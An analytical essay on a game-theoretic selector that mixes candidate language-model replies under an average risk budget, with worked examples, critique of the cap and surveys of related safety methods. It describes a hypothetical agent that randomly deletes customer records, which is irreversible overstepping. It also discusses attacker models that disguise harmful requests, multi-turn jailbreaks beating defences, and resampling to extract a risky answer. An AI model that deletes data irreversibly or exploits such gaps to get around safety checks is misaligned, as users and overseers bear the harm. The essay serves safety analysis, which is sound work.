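Nguyen and Tran-Thanh treat the fallback as the blueprint and the mixture as the adapted strategy. The risk budget *T* is how much more risk the mixture may carry than the fallback. Strict adaptation safety would require *T* to be zero, while a positive *T* lets the agent accept some extra risk in return for more helpful replies.

The analogy with poker is loose. A poker program calculates how exploitable a strategy is by computing the opponent's best response. The safety game uses a scorer to estimate the risk of each reply, but doesn't compute what a malicious user would do with it.

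Let *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ be the helpfulness and risk scores of candidate *i*, and let *h*ₛ and *s*ₛ be the fallback's. The differences

*M*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − *h*ₛ and Δᵢ = *s*ᵢ − *s*ₛ

are the helpfulness and risk that the candidate adds to the fallback. Both are zero for the fallback itself. If πᵢ is the probability of sending candidate *i*, the selector has to

maximise Σ πᵢ*M*ᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ *T*,

with probabilities that are at least zero and add up to one. This is a linear program, because the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknown probabilities. Ordinary software solves it outside the language model, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model does arithmetic. As long as *T* is zero or more, sending the fallback every time is within the limit and scores zero, so the best mixture never scores below the fallback on helpfulness.

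Suppose the question about a strong chemical reaction has these possible replies, with invented scores, and the budget is 0.6:

| Reply | Added helpfulness (*M*) | Added risk (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced answer | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Detailed answer | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A filter that applies the limit of 0.6 to each answer separately rejects the detailed answer and sends the balanced one, for a helpfulness of 1.2. But the balanced answer uses only half the budget. The linear program spends the rest by sending the detailed answer some of the time. If it does so with probability *q*, the average added risk is

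0.3(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q* = 0.3 + 1.2*q*,

which reaches 0.6 when *q* is 0.25. So the best mixture is 75% balanced and 25% detailed, with a helpfulness of 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.4. The gain over the filter comes entirely from sending one user in four an answer that is over the limit on its own.

The system gets that gain only if it draws the reply at random. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's pseudocode instead sends the candidate with the highest probability. In this example, that is always the balanced answer, which the filter would also have sent.

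### Why two candidates are enough

Some optimal mixture uses at most two candidates, however many there are. For example, a mixture of 20% fallback, 50% balanced and 30% detailed also has an average added risk of 0.6, but its helpfulness is only 1.2. Moving the fallback's 20 percentage points and 5 of the detailed answer's to the balanced answer keeps the average risk at 0.6 and raises helpfulness to 1.4.

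A move like this is possible whenever a mixture contains three or more candidates, because the selector only has to hold the total probability and the total risk constant. Helpfulness changes at a steady rate as the probabilities shift, so if shifting them one way lowers it, shifting them the other way raises it. The selector can therefore keep shifting them in a direction that doesn't lower helpfulness until some candidate's probability reaches zero, then repeat until only two candidates are left.

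So a deployer doesn't strictly need linear-programming software. Ten candidates and a fallback make 55 pairs, and a short loop can find the best mixture of each pair and keep the best one overall.

### The price of risk

Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of the safety game's program puts a price μ on each unit of added risk. At that price, candidate *i* has a net value of *M*ᵢ − μΔᵢ. The dual takes the highest net value and adds the value of the whole budget at the same price:

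*g*(μ) = maxᵢ(*M*ᵢ − μΔᵢ) + μ*T*.

For any μ ≥ 0, *g*(μ) is an upper limit on the helpfulness the selector can achieve. This is because a mixture's average net value can't exceed the highest net value of any candidate, and the risk of a mixture within the budget, multiplied by μ, is at most μ*T*. The lowest of these limits equals the best achievable helpfulness, by the duality theorem of linear programming.

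In the example, the detailed answer has the highest net value when the multiplier is 0, and *g* is 2.0. When the multiplier is 1, the balanced answer has the highest net value, and *g* is 1.5. The minimum of *g* is at a multiplier of 0.67, where both answers have a net value of 1.0. Adding 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the budget gives 1.4, the same value as the mixture found above.

A deployer who is unsure where to set the budget can check how much helpfulness each extra unit would add. At *T* = 0.6 the rate is 0.67, so raising *T* to 0.7 would add 0.067 to helpfulness. Below 0.3 the rate is 4, because any increase lets the selector replace fallbacks with balanced answers. Above 1.5 it is zero, since the selector can already send the detailed answer every time. With these candidates, a deployer would have good reason to raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.3, and much less reason to go beyond that.

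The shadow price also shows whether adding another candidate would improve the mixture. An answer with *M* = 1.5 and Δ = 0.9 is more helpful than the balanced one, but its net value is only 0.9. The balanced and detailed answers each have a net value of 1.0, so the new one would not enter the mixture.

A system can use such a penalty without treating the problem as a game. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) steers an unmodified model while it writes, using one scorer for quality and another for harm. It turns the limit on harm into a penalty in the same way, leaving a convex problem with one unknown.

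### The game behind the program

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive their program from a game between the model and the user. The model has to choose one mixture with no information about whether the user means harm. The game then enters one of two modes at random. Helpfulness mode stands for a harmless user, and the model receives *M*ᵢ for the reply it sends. Safety mode stands for a malicious or ambiguous user, and the model incurs a penalty if its added risk is above *T*. Helpfulness mode has probability 1/(β + 1) and safety mode has probability β/(β + 1), where β is a positive number that the deployer sets. A number λ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the penalty applies.

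Write *M*(π) for the mixture's average added helpfulness and *R*(π) for its average added risk. With a hard limit on risk, the model's expected payoff is

*M*(π)/(β + 1) − [β/(β + 1)] × λ × (*R*(π) − *T*).

The model chooses π to make this as large as possible, while λ takes the value that makes it as small as possible. Multiplying everything by β + 1 doesn't change the best choices, and writing μ for βλ gives

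max over π, min over 0 ≤ μ ≤ β, of *M*(π) − μ(*R*(π) − *T*).

If the mixture is within the budget, the payoff is lowest when μ is zero, which leaves *M*(π). If the mixture is over the budget, the payoff is lowest when μ is β, which subtracts β for each unit of excess risk. When β is high enough that going over the budget never gives the model a better result, its best choice is the most helpful mixture within the budget, which is the solution to the linear program.

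"High enough" means at least as high as the price of risk, so any β of 0.67 or more works in the example. With β at 0.5, sending the detailed answer every time yields 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.55, which beats the 1.4 from staying within the budget. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh set β to 10 in their experiments, which is high enough for these candidates but not for all. If the only alternative to the fallback has *M* = 2.0 and Δ = 0.1, and *T* is 0.05, the price of risk is 20. Under the linear program, the agent sends that answer half the time, but under the game with β = 10 it sends it every time and goes over the budget.

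Ge and colleagues dealt with the same problem in poker. They prove that if β is too low, the opponent will apply the full penalty with certainty in at least one situation, which is a sign to raise β. They also prove that any loss of safety is at most the range of possible payoffs divided by β. Similarly, in the safety game, the excess over the budget is at most the highest *M* among the candidates, divided by β. A deployer who solves the linear program directly does not need β.

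β/(β + 1) is the probability of safety mode, but it isn't an estimate of anything, including the share of users who mean harm. Raising β from 10 to 100 raises this probability from 91% to 99%, yet the mixture in the worked example stays the same. The deployer's view of how dangerous the users are has to go into *T*.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also describe λ as the model's safety control, the probability that it gives the chosen reply and faces the penalty instead of opting out. This conflicts with their formula, which minimises over λ. If the model controlled λ, it could exceed the budget without penalty by setting λ to zero. λ makes more sense as an opponent's move, or simply as the Lagrange multiplier on the risk budget divided by β.

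The linear program is correct despite this confusion, which probably comes from the numbering of the players. Ge and colleagues' poker game has the same weights when the opponent can be in only one situation, and player 1 controls λ there too. But their player 1 is the opponent, like Ann in the coin game, who could opt out, while player 1 in the safety game is the model. The same switch would also explain why Nguyen and Tran-Thanh say that the model knows which mode chance has picked, when in the poker game only the opponent knows. A model that knew the mode could send the detailed answer in helpfulness mode and the fallback in safety mode, so it wouldn't need to compromise.

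### Allowing for errors in the scores

Suppose the selector has only estimated risk scores, and each estimate *s̃*ᵢ is within ε of the true score *s*ᵢ for every candidate and for the fallback. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that the selector can still keep the mixture's true added risk within the budget *T* by limiting the estimated added risk to at most *T* − 2ε.

The proof is short. A candidate's added risk is the difference between two scores, and each score may be wrong by ε, so

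Δᵢ − Δ̃ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ − *s̃*ᵢ) − (*s*ₛ − *s̃*ₛ) ≤ 2ε.

Averaging over the mixture gives

Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ Σ πᵢΔ̃ᵢ + 2ε ≤ (*T* − 2ε) + 2ε = *T*.

Errors in the helpfulness scores don't affect this guarantee, though they can lead the selector to a less useful reply. The protection is expensive, as the worked example shows if its numbers are now the scorer's estimates:

| Possible error (ε) | Tightened budget | Best mixture | Helpfulness |
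|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 75% balanced, 25% detailed | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 92% balanced, 8% detailed | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% balanced, 33% fallback | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% fallback | 0 |

On the logarithmic scale that self-probing uses, an error of 0.3 is the difference between a 10% and a 13.5% share of YES. Few scorers are that accurate. For a deployer who estimates the share by asking twenty times, a single stray YES could move the score by 1.10, so the theorem would require a budget far above 0.6 before it allowed anything but the fallback. (If the tightened budget is negative, even the fallback exceeds it on paper. The system can still send it, because its added risk is zero by definition.)

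Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest estimating ε by repeating the scoring question, rewording it, or comparing the scores with human judgements, and then choosing a value that the observed errors rarely exceed. Comparing with human judgements is the best of these methods, because repeating a question reveals only random error. A consistent error does no harm if it raises every reply's score by the same amount, because subtracting the fallback's score removes it. But if the scorer underrates the danger of chemistry instructions in particular, the error remains, because the fallback contains no such instructions.

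The bound also has to hold for every candidate, because the linear program tends to select answers whose risk the scorer has underestimated. This is harder to ensure with more candidates. If each score has a 1% chance of being off by more than ε, the chance that at least one of eleven scores is off by that much can be as high as 11%. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's guarantee then holds with probability at least 89%.

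### Instability at the limit, and a softer penalty

When the most helpful candidate is over the budget, the best mixture always uses the budget in full. If it left some unused, the selector could send the most helpful candidate slightly more often and gain helpfulness while staying within the limit. (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's proof takes the extra probability from the fallback, which doesn't work when the best mixture contains no fallback, as in the example. Their conclusion still holds.)

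They worry that near the limit, tiny changes in the scores can change the choice. If the example had a fourth candidate with an added risk of 0.6 and a helpfulness of 1.39, the selector would never send it, because the mixture of balanced and detailed answers scores 1.40. But if the fourth candidate's helpfulness rose by just 0.02, to 1.41, the selector would send it every time.

That could be a nuisance for a company that wants consistent answers, but it barely reduces helpfulness and doesn't change the average risk. A per-answer filter is more sensitive to small changes in the budget. With a budget of exactly 0.3, the filter and the linear program both send the balanced answer every time. If the budget drops to 0.29, the linear program still sends that answer 97% of the time, while the filter always sends the fallback.

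Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also offer a variant with a penalty that rises smoothly around the limit. It uses the sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, with a number κ that sets how steep the climb is:

max over π, min over 0 ≤ μ ≤ β, of *M*(π) − μσ(κ[*R*(π) − *T*]).

This change removes the opponent's decision. The sigmoid is above zero everywhere, even far below the limit, so the lowest payoff always comes from setting μ to β. What remains is an ordinary penalty:

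max over π of *M*(π) − βσ(κ[*R*(π) − *T*]).

The effect depends heavily on the settings. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used β = 10 and a steepness of 30, which give a mixture exactly at the limit a penalty of 5. That is more than the helpfulness of any answer in the example, so the best mixture stays well below the limit. Its average added risk is about 0.40, and the agent sends the detailed answer only 8% of the time.

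However, the penalty can never exceed β, no matter how dangerous the answer is. With β at 0.5, the detailed answer is worth at least 1.5 after the penalty and beats every safer mixture, even if its added risk is 15 instead of 1.5. With β at 10, an answer would need a lead of about ten points of helpfulness to be chosen regardless of its risk. Ten points on the logarithmic scale is a factor of 22,000. Such a lead is unlikely, but possible when the model gives the other replies almost no chance of being helpful.

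The smooth version is no longer a linear program, so a general-purpose solver may return a mixture that is only locally optimal. The selector can avoid this by searching over the average risk alone, because the penalty is fixed at any given average risk and the best mixture there again needs at most two candidates. In the published version of their paper, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh keep the hard limit for deployment and use the sigmoid for sensitivity tests.

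### Other games

Other researchers have also described the choice of a reply as a game, with different players and different demands on access.

The answer a language model is most likely to write is not always the one it rates as correct when asked. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tries to reconcile the two through a game whose players are on the same side. A generator receives the instruction "correct" or "incorrect", chosen at random, and picks an answer from a fixed list. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

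The players could score perfectly by agreeing on an arbitrary code. If the question were where Barack Obama was born, the generator could use "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and the discriminator could learn to interpret the answers that way. Jacob and colleagues prevent this by penalising both players for moving far from the model's original probabilities.

The method needs no training, and its 5,000 rounds of adjustment take about a fifth of a second. On a set of hard grade-school science questions, it raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model from 47.3% to 58.3%, above the 56.0% reported for a LLaMA model nine times as large. But it needs the model's probability for each complete answer, so text-only access is not enough. It also has no separate measure of risk, so the two players could agree on the toxic-gas answer to the chemistry question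 because the chemistry is accurate.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, set up a game between the model and an opponent that decides how much each aim counts. If the aims are helpfulness and safety, the opponent puts more weight on whichever one the model is doing worse on. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so the model does well only by raising its worst score. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Son and colleagues use the minimax theorem, which lets them swap the order of the two players' choices, to reduce the game to a convex problem with one unknown weight for each aim.

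This approach needs no risk budget, but it needs scores that are comparable across aims, because adding a constant to one of them can change the reply. In the worked example, suppose the helpfulness score is *M* and the safety score is −Δ. The lower of the two scores is 0 for the fallback, −0.3 for the balanced answer and −1.5 for the detailed one, so the fallback is the best of the three. If the safety score is 0.6 − Δ instead, the balanced answer's lower score becomes 0.3 and it beats the fallback.

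Son and colleagues' main experiments chose among 16 possible continuations after every 16 tokens. This requires a model the deployer can run itself and trained predictors of how each unfinished reply will score. Generating 100 tokens took 3.28 seconds, about ten times as long as usual. With GPT-4o as the judge, the lowest score across the aims was higher for the method's replies than for the original model's in 59.1% of comparisons, against 57.6% for a version that weighted the aims equally. If each continuation is a complete reply, the method becomes a form of best-of-*N* with worst-case weights, which a deployer with text-only access could approximate.

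*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, which changes the model itself and so requires access to its weights. An attacker model rewords a request without changing its meaning, and a defender model replies. The two train simultaneously, each adjusting to the other. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one, so it learns to provoke both failures.

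Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker only for getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. They avoided a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, because the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. They also use separate models for the two roles because, they argue, a model that can write attacks when prompted is not safe to deploy.

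A deployer can't train a black-box model this way. But the attacker only needs to send text, and Paulus and colleagues found that the attacker works as a general-purpose tool for probing other models. A deployer could run it against the finished system to see which rewordings get past the scorer.

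## What the risk cap guarantees and what it does not

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe the risk budget *T* as a hard cap on each prompt. The cap does apply to each prompt separately, because the selector solves a new linear program for every message. A very safe reply to one user therefore can't make room for a dangerous reply to another.

Some training methods lack this protection. Safe RLHF, which several later methods build on, trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score across all messages under a limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem this creates "safety compensation". In their example, a model's replies to two messages have harm scores of −10 and 5, and any score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even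 though one reply is unsafe. They also took a model whose average was already under the limit, though nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and trained it further. Training under the average limit did not make it safer, but penalising each unsafe reply for how far its score was above zero did.

Calling the safety game's cap "hard" is more doubtful. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "hard constraint" for a rule that gives every unsafe reply zero probability, and calls a limit on average harm a relaxation that doesn't strictly enforce safety. By that standard, the cap is also a relaxation, because safe candidates can offset risky ones within a single message.

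### An average over random draws

The cap limits the average added risk across the replies the mixture might send, so a single reply can exceed it. In the worked example, the cap is 0.6, and the best mixture sends the detailed answer a quarter of the time. That answer has an added risk of 1.5, or 2.5 times the cap. If a thousand people send the question, about 250 of them get the detailed answer.

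Someone who wants the detailed answer can also keep asking. If every request gets a fresh draw, the chance of getting that answer at least once is 76% in five attempts and 94% in ten. The deployer can store the first draw and reuse it when the user repeats the same message, but a small change in wording gets around that.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety on average from the safety of every reply a model might send. It trains an attacker model to disguise harmful requests and a defender model to answer them, and counts a reply as safe if it earns the defender a score of at least zero. The paper proves that if every message has a safe reply, such as a refusal, and the defender always responds as well as it can, then every reply it has any chance of sending is safe. A refusal scores at least zero, so the highest available score is also at least zero. A defender that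 chooses among several replies at random gets the highest possible average only if each of them has the top score, so all of them are safe.

They contrast this with a theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which studies a similar game. They read that theorem as ensuring only that the average reply to each prompt is safe.

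The *MAGIC* proof doesn't apply to the safety game, because a limit on average risk changes which replies the best mixture contains. Those replies still score equally, but the score is now helpfulness minus a penalty for risk, so the detailed answer can match the balanced one if it is helpful enough to offset its danger. Constraints commonly produce mixtures like this. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) proves that the best unconstrained classifier is deterministic, while the best constrained classifier is in general a random mixture of a few deterministic ones.

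Real training only approximates the equilibrium that Wen and colleagues assume. On one set of disguised requests, their method cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful replies from 70.1% to 19.8%. But attackers who could spread an attack over several turns and try ten strategies per request still succeeded on 85.4% of requests. The theorem gives a better definition of safety than an average does, but it doesn't describe any model trained so far.

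### Always sending the likeliest candidate

The published version of the safety game draws the reply at random by default. For deployments that need the same result every time, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest in a footnote that the deployer fix the random seed or always send the candidate with the highest probability.

Sending the most likely candidate can break the cap. If the deployer in the worked example raises the budget to 1.2, the best mixture is 25% balanced and 75% detailed. The system then sends everyone the detailed answer, whose added risk of 1.5 exceeds the cap.

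This happens whenever the budget is closer to the riskier answer's added risk than to the safer one's, which in this example means any budget between 0.9 and 1.5. Always sending the safer answer avoids the problem, because its added risk can't be higher than the mixture's average.

### Averages of logarithms

The risk scores are logarithms of probabilities, so averaging them gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, not of the ordinary average. Suppose one answer has a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, another has a 0.001 probability, and the system sends each half the time. The true average is about 0.25, but the geometric mean is about 0.022.

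If the fallback's unsafe probability is 0.02, as in the baking-soda example, this mixture has an added risk of 0.11. That is well within a budget of 0.6, even though half the users get an answer that is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so the cap can understate a mixture's average risk. For example, cutting one answer's risk from 0.1% to 0.01% and raising another's from 5% to 50% cancel out on the logarithmic scale, but the first change prevents nine unsafe replies in 10,000 while the second adds 4,500.

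As a result, adding a very safe candidate can make the system more dangerous. Suppose the most helpful candidate is certain to be unsafe, the fallback's unsafe probability is 0.02 and the budget is 0.6. If the selector can choose only between that candidate and the fallback, the cap lets it send the unsafe candidate up to 15% of the time. Adding a third candidate with an unsafe probability of 0.0001 raises that limit to 64%.

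### Budgets below zero

The theory assumes that *T* is zero or more. But Nguyen and Tran-Thanh set *T* to −2 in their main comparison of selectors on SORRY-Bench, the set of unsafe requests with ready-made replies. Since *e*^−2 is 0.135, the geometric mean of the mixture's unsafe probabilities must then be at most 13.5% of the fallback's.

The fallback has an added risk of zero, so it exceeds this cap. If no candidate has an added risk of −2 or less, the linear program has no solution, and the algorithm sends the fallback anyway. This still satisfies adaptation safety, which only requires the result to be no riskier than the fallback on the logarithmic scale. The best mixture can also be less helpful than the fallback, which can't happen when *T* is zero or more.

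The results suggest why the budget had to be negative. A budget of zero should make the mixture no riskier than a refusal, but at zero the selector gave an average probability of 39.7% to replies that humans had marked as real help with an unsafe request, compared with 15.5% at −2. Averaging logarithms may explain part of this gap between expected and observed risk, and errors by the scorer, Llama-Guard, may explain the rest.

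Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also tried budgets of −5 and −10. They report that Llama-Guard's scores on this benchmark ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. A budget of −5 requires the fallback to be at least 148 times as risky as the safest candidate, but even a fallback with a score of 1 would be only 100 times as risky. If the reported range is exact, neither budget had a solution for any message, and the algorithm should have sent the fallback every time. Instead, both settings produced human-approved replies for 436 of the 440 requests, the same number as a rule that always picks the safest candidate. The code probably picked the safest candidate when it found no solution.

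A deployer should therefore tune *T* on labelled examples, as Nguyen and Tran-Thanh did with a small sample from each task. A regulator or customer can't tell from *T* alone how often the agent will give a harmful reply.

### Errors in small probabilities

The robustness theorem relies on ε, a bound on the error in every risk score. Such a bound is hard to justify when the scores are logarithms of small probabilities. If a reply's true unsafe probability is 0.1% and the scorer estimates 0.001%, the estimate is off by about 0.1 percentage points. On the logarithmic scale the error is 4.6, and under the theorem the budget would fall by twice that, 9.2.

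Human judgement doesn't supply the bound either. If reviewers agree that a reply is safe, its true risk is zero and the logarithm of that risk is minus infinity, so no finite ε is large enough. If the fallback literally carried no risk, as stipulated, every other reply would have an infinite added risk.

The proof needs less than the theorem assumes. Only underestimating a candidate's risk or overestimating the fallback's can push the true risk over the budget, so a deployer could bound those two errors separately and ignore the rest. But underestimates are common. Llama-Guard scored 42% of the unsafe SORRY-Bench replies below 0.5. If the true risk of such a reply is 1, each of those errors is at least 0.69, which exceeds the budget of 0.6.

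Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also added random noise to Llama-Guard's scores and found that the selector's results got worse only gradually. This suggests that the selector tolerates some random error, but the test didn't cover consistent bias because the noise was independent for each candidate.

### The case for an average cap

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh chose an average cap because, they argue, exploitability belongs to a mixed strategy as a whole and not to each action in it. That is true of poker, where a bluff that would lose money if used every time can make money when used occasionally, and a player can win back the chips lost on one hand. But a user who receives a dangerous recipe keeps it, even if the other possible replies were harmless.

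They also argue that a filter wastes information, since it uses a candidate's risk only to pass or fail it. With a cap on average risk, a borderline answer can still reach some users if safer answers offset it. They report that on SORRY-Bench, this kind of cap produced human-approved replies to more requests than any filter threshold they tried.

A service that handles a million messages will send some bad replies whatever it does. If the harms are small and similar in size, the deployer mostly cares about their expected number, which is the average probability of harm multiplied by the number of messages. This seems right for harms such as a wrong dosage of houseplant fertiliser, but it supports a cap on the average probability of harm rather than on the average logarithm of that probability.

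Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how they should behave, also suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message, because choosing a reply is then more like setting a policy. The exercise is meant to find the best way to respond to all of them, so it doesn't justify sending a random quarter of them something riskier.

### Repairs and their cost

The most important repair is to measure risk in probabilities. The selector still solves a linear program, but Δ becomes the candidate's unsafe probability minus the fallback's. If the deployer wants an average unsafe probability of at most 0.05, and the two answers again have unsafe probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, a limit on the geometric mean would allow the riskier answer 63% of the time, for a true average of 0.315, while a limit on the ordinary average would allow it 9.8% of the time.

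Capping risk on a probability scale sacrifices some helpfulness and requires checking scores against human judgement so that they really are probabilities. Differences between very small risks also almost disappear on this scale, so for a subject where one harmful reply in 10,000 is too many, the deployer needs a separate, much smaller budget. The robustness theorem still holds, and the errors are easier to estimate, but an error of two percentage points uses up four points of the budget.

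A deployer who keeps the logarithms can at least count only risk above the limit, an idea Peng and colleagues used in training. Here that means replacing every negative Δ with zero, so that a candidate safer than the fallback can't offset a dangerous one. In the example with the certainly harmful answer, this brings the 64% back down to 15%.

That is still too much for an answer that is certain to cause harm, so the deployer also needs a ceiling on each answer's risk. The selector discards every answer above the ceiling before solving the program with the rest. The table uses the original worked example with a budget of 0.6. The "intermediate" answer has a helpfulness of 1.5 and an added risk of 0.9.

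| Rule | Replies sent | Highest added risk of any reply | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cap only | 75% balanced, 25% detailed | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| Average cap and a ceiling of 1.0 | 100% balanced | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| The same, with the intermediate answer available | 50% balanced, 50% intermediate | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Most helpful answer within 0.6 | 100% balanced | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The ceiling lowers helpfulness by 0.20 with the original candidates, but by only 0.05 once the intermediate answer is available. Without a ceiling, the selector did not choose that answer. So a deployer who adopts a ceiling should work harder to produce candidates just below it, for example by asking the model to revise the detailed answer.

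The last rule in the table uses no randomness, and every reply it sends is within the budget. It is the threshold filter that Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue against. As described earlier, a slight cut in the budget can make it replace a good answer with the fallback, but it is much easier to explain to someone who has received a bad reply.

All these repairs limit the risk as measured by the scorer, so a dangerous reply with a low score still gets through. Methods with stronger guarantees mostly need more access to the model. Chittepu and colleagues describe training methods that limit harm with high confidence, or limit the whole distribution of harm scores. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for safe replies with a probability approaching one without changing the weights, but their method works on the model's internal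 state, which a deployer with a black-box model can't read.

### When the candidates are actions

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest using the safety game for agents that choose between tool calls, such as searching a database or sending an email. For example, an agent tidying a company's customer records could ask for confirmation, archive the old records or delete them. If these options have the same scores as the fallback, the balanced answer and the detailed answer, respectively, the agent deletes the old records one time in four.

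Random choice is much harder to defend when the agent can do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A person who reads a bad reply may still ignore it or check it, but nobody gets a chance to object once the file is gone. The company has lost its records even if the agent would probably have archived them. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

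Agents also take many steps. If each step carries a 1% chance of a destructive action, a 100-step task includes at least one 63% of the time. A limit on the average over a whole task doesn't prevent extreme cases either. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a policy can meet an average limit and still exceed it by any amount, provided it does so rarely enough.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the variation with an agent that gains one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right and stops. With a strict limit of five units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. With an average limit of five, the best policy goes left with a probability of 5/6 at every step. One in six of its runs does no damage, and about one in seven does more than ten units.

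Anthropic's constitution treats reversibility as one factor in how serious a harm is. For the worst harms, it sets hard constraints that filter individual actions instead of weighing harms against benefits, and refusing always satisfies them. A deployer can build a similar filter into a selector by removing every irreversible action whose risk exceeds a strict ceiling before the program runs, and making a request for human confirmation the fallback. The risk budget then has to be zero or more, because even asking for confirmation would exceed a negative budget.

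For a single choice, the selector can easily find the best permitted action by checking each candidate. Planning a long task is harder. The best random plan under an average limit is quick to compute, but finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. McMahan gives an algorithm that efficiently finds nearly optimal deterministic plans, including under limits that must hold in every run or at every step.

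## What the safety game experiments found

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested the safety game on five language models with public weights: Llama-3.2-1B, LLaMA-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. The last part of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. These models are much weaker than the ones most deployers now use through an API, but anyone who runs them can read the token probabilities that self-probing needs.

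In the main tests, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the selector with six ranking methods that Jacob and colleagues had used for the Consensus Game. One picks the answer the model is most likely to write, another picks the answer the model is most likely to label correct, and the other four adjust or combine these rankings. None has a separate risk score. They left out the simplest alternative, sending the model's ordinary reply, because they wanted to compare ways of choosing from the same list of answers. So the main results don't show whether a deployer would do better with the game than with the model alone.

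### The four main tests

| Test | Size | The selector's task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 221 questions | Pick the most helpful, honest and harmless answer | Share correct |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions, 662 of them used | Pick one of ten short answers the model wrote | Share worded more like true answers than false ones |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 questions | Pick the safe option | Share correct |
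| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe requests | Pick one of 16 ready-made replies | Fulfilment rate and refusal quality |

To vary the ten answers for TruthfulQA, the researchers told the model to decide at random, without revealing its choices, whether each answer would be correct and whether it would sound unsafe. They scored the chosen answer with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. An answer passes if it overlaps more with the true reference answers than with the false ones. This is a crude measure of truth, since "you can see the Great Wall from the Moon" shares almost all its words with the correct denial.

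Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* by writing or collecting ten requests on each of 44 topics, from fraud to legal advice. Human annotators marked a reply as fulfilment if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request, even if it opened with a warning or an apology. They marked all other replies as refusals. For each request, half of the 16 replies answer altered versions, such as a translation or a cipher. Some of those replies are nonsense or just repeat the request, but a selector that picks one still gets credit for a safe choice.

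The expected human fulfilment rate (fulfilment rate) is the chance that the selector sends a reply the annotators marked as fulfilment. For one request, the rate is Σ πᵢ*y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for such a reply and 0 for a refusal. The reported figure is the average over all 440 requests. A mixture of 75% refusal and 25% fulfilment has a rate of 0.25.

Refusal quality measures how informative the refusals are, as rated from 1 to 3 by another model, Qwen2.5-32B. The average covers only requests where the selector picked a reply that humans had marked as safe.

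### Results on questions with set answers

The safety game had the best result, or tied for it, in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and test, counting SORRY-Bench by its fulfilment rate. This table covers the other three tests and gives the game's score first, then the best score among the six baselines, in per cent.

| Model | HHH | TruthfulQA | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.3 / 65.2 | 51.4 / 46.6 | 39.0 / 44.6 |
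| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.9 / 72.9 | 50.4 / 50.1 | 54.8 / 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 / 65.6 | 50.3 / 47.8 | 56.1 / 52.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 69.2 / 75.1 | 50.9 / 51.1 | 54.4 / 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.5 / 71.5 | 54.7 / 52.1 | 60.1 / 57.4 |

The SafetyBench results are the strongest. On the four larger models, the game beat the best baseline by 2.7 to 9.1 points. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report improvements of 9 to 15 points, but that range fits only LLaMA-2-7B, and only if the weaker baselines are included.

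The gains were checked with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two methods got right. On GPT-OSS-20B, where the gain was smallest, only the game was right on 2,250 questions and only the best baseline was right on 1,938. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear less than once in 10,000 tries. All 24 comparisons on the four larger models met that threshold.

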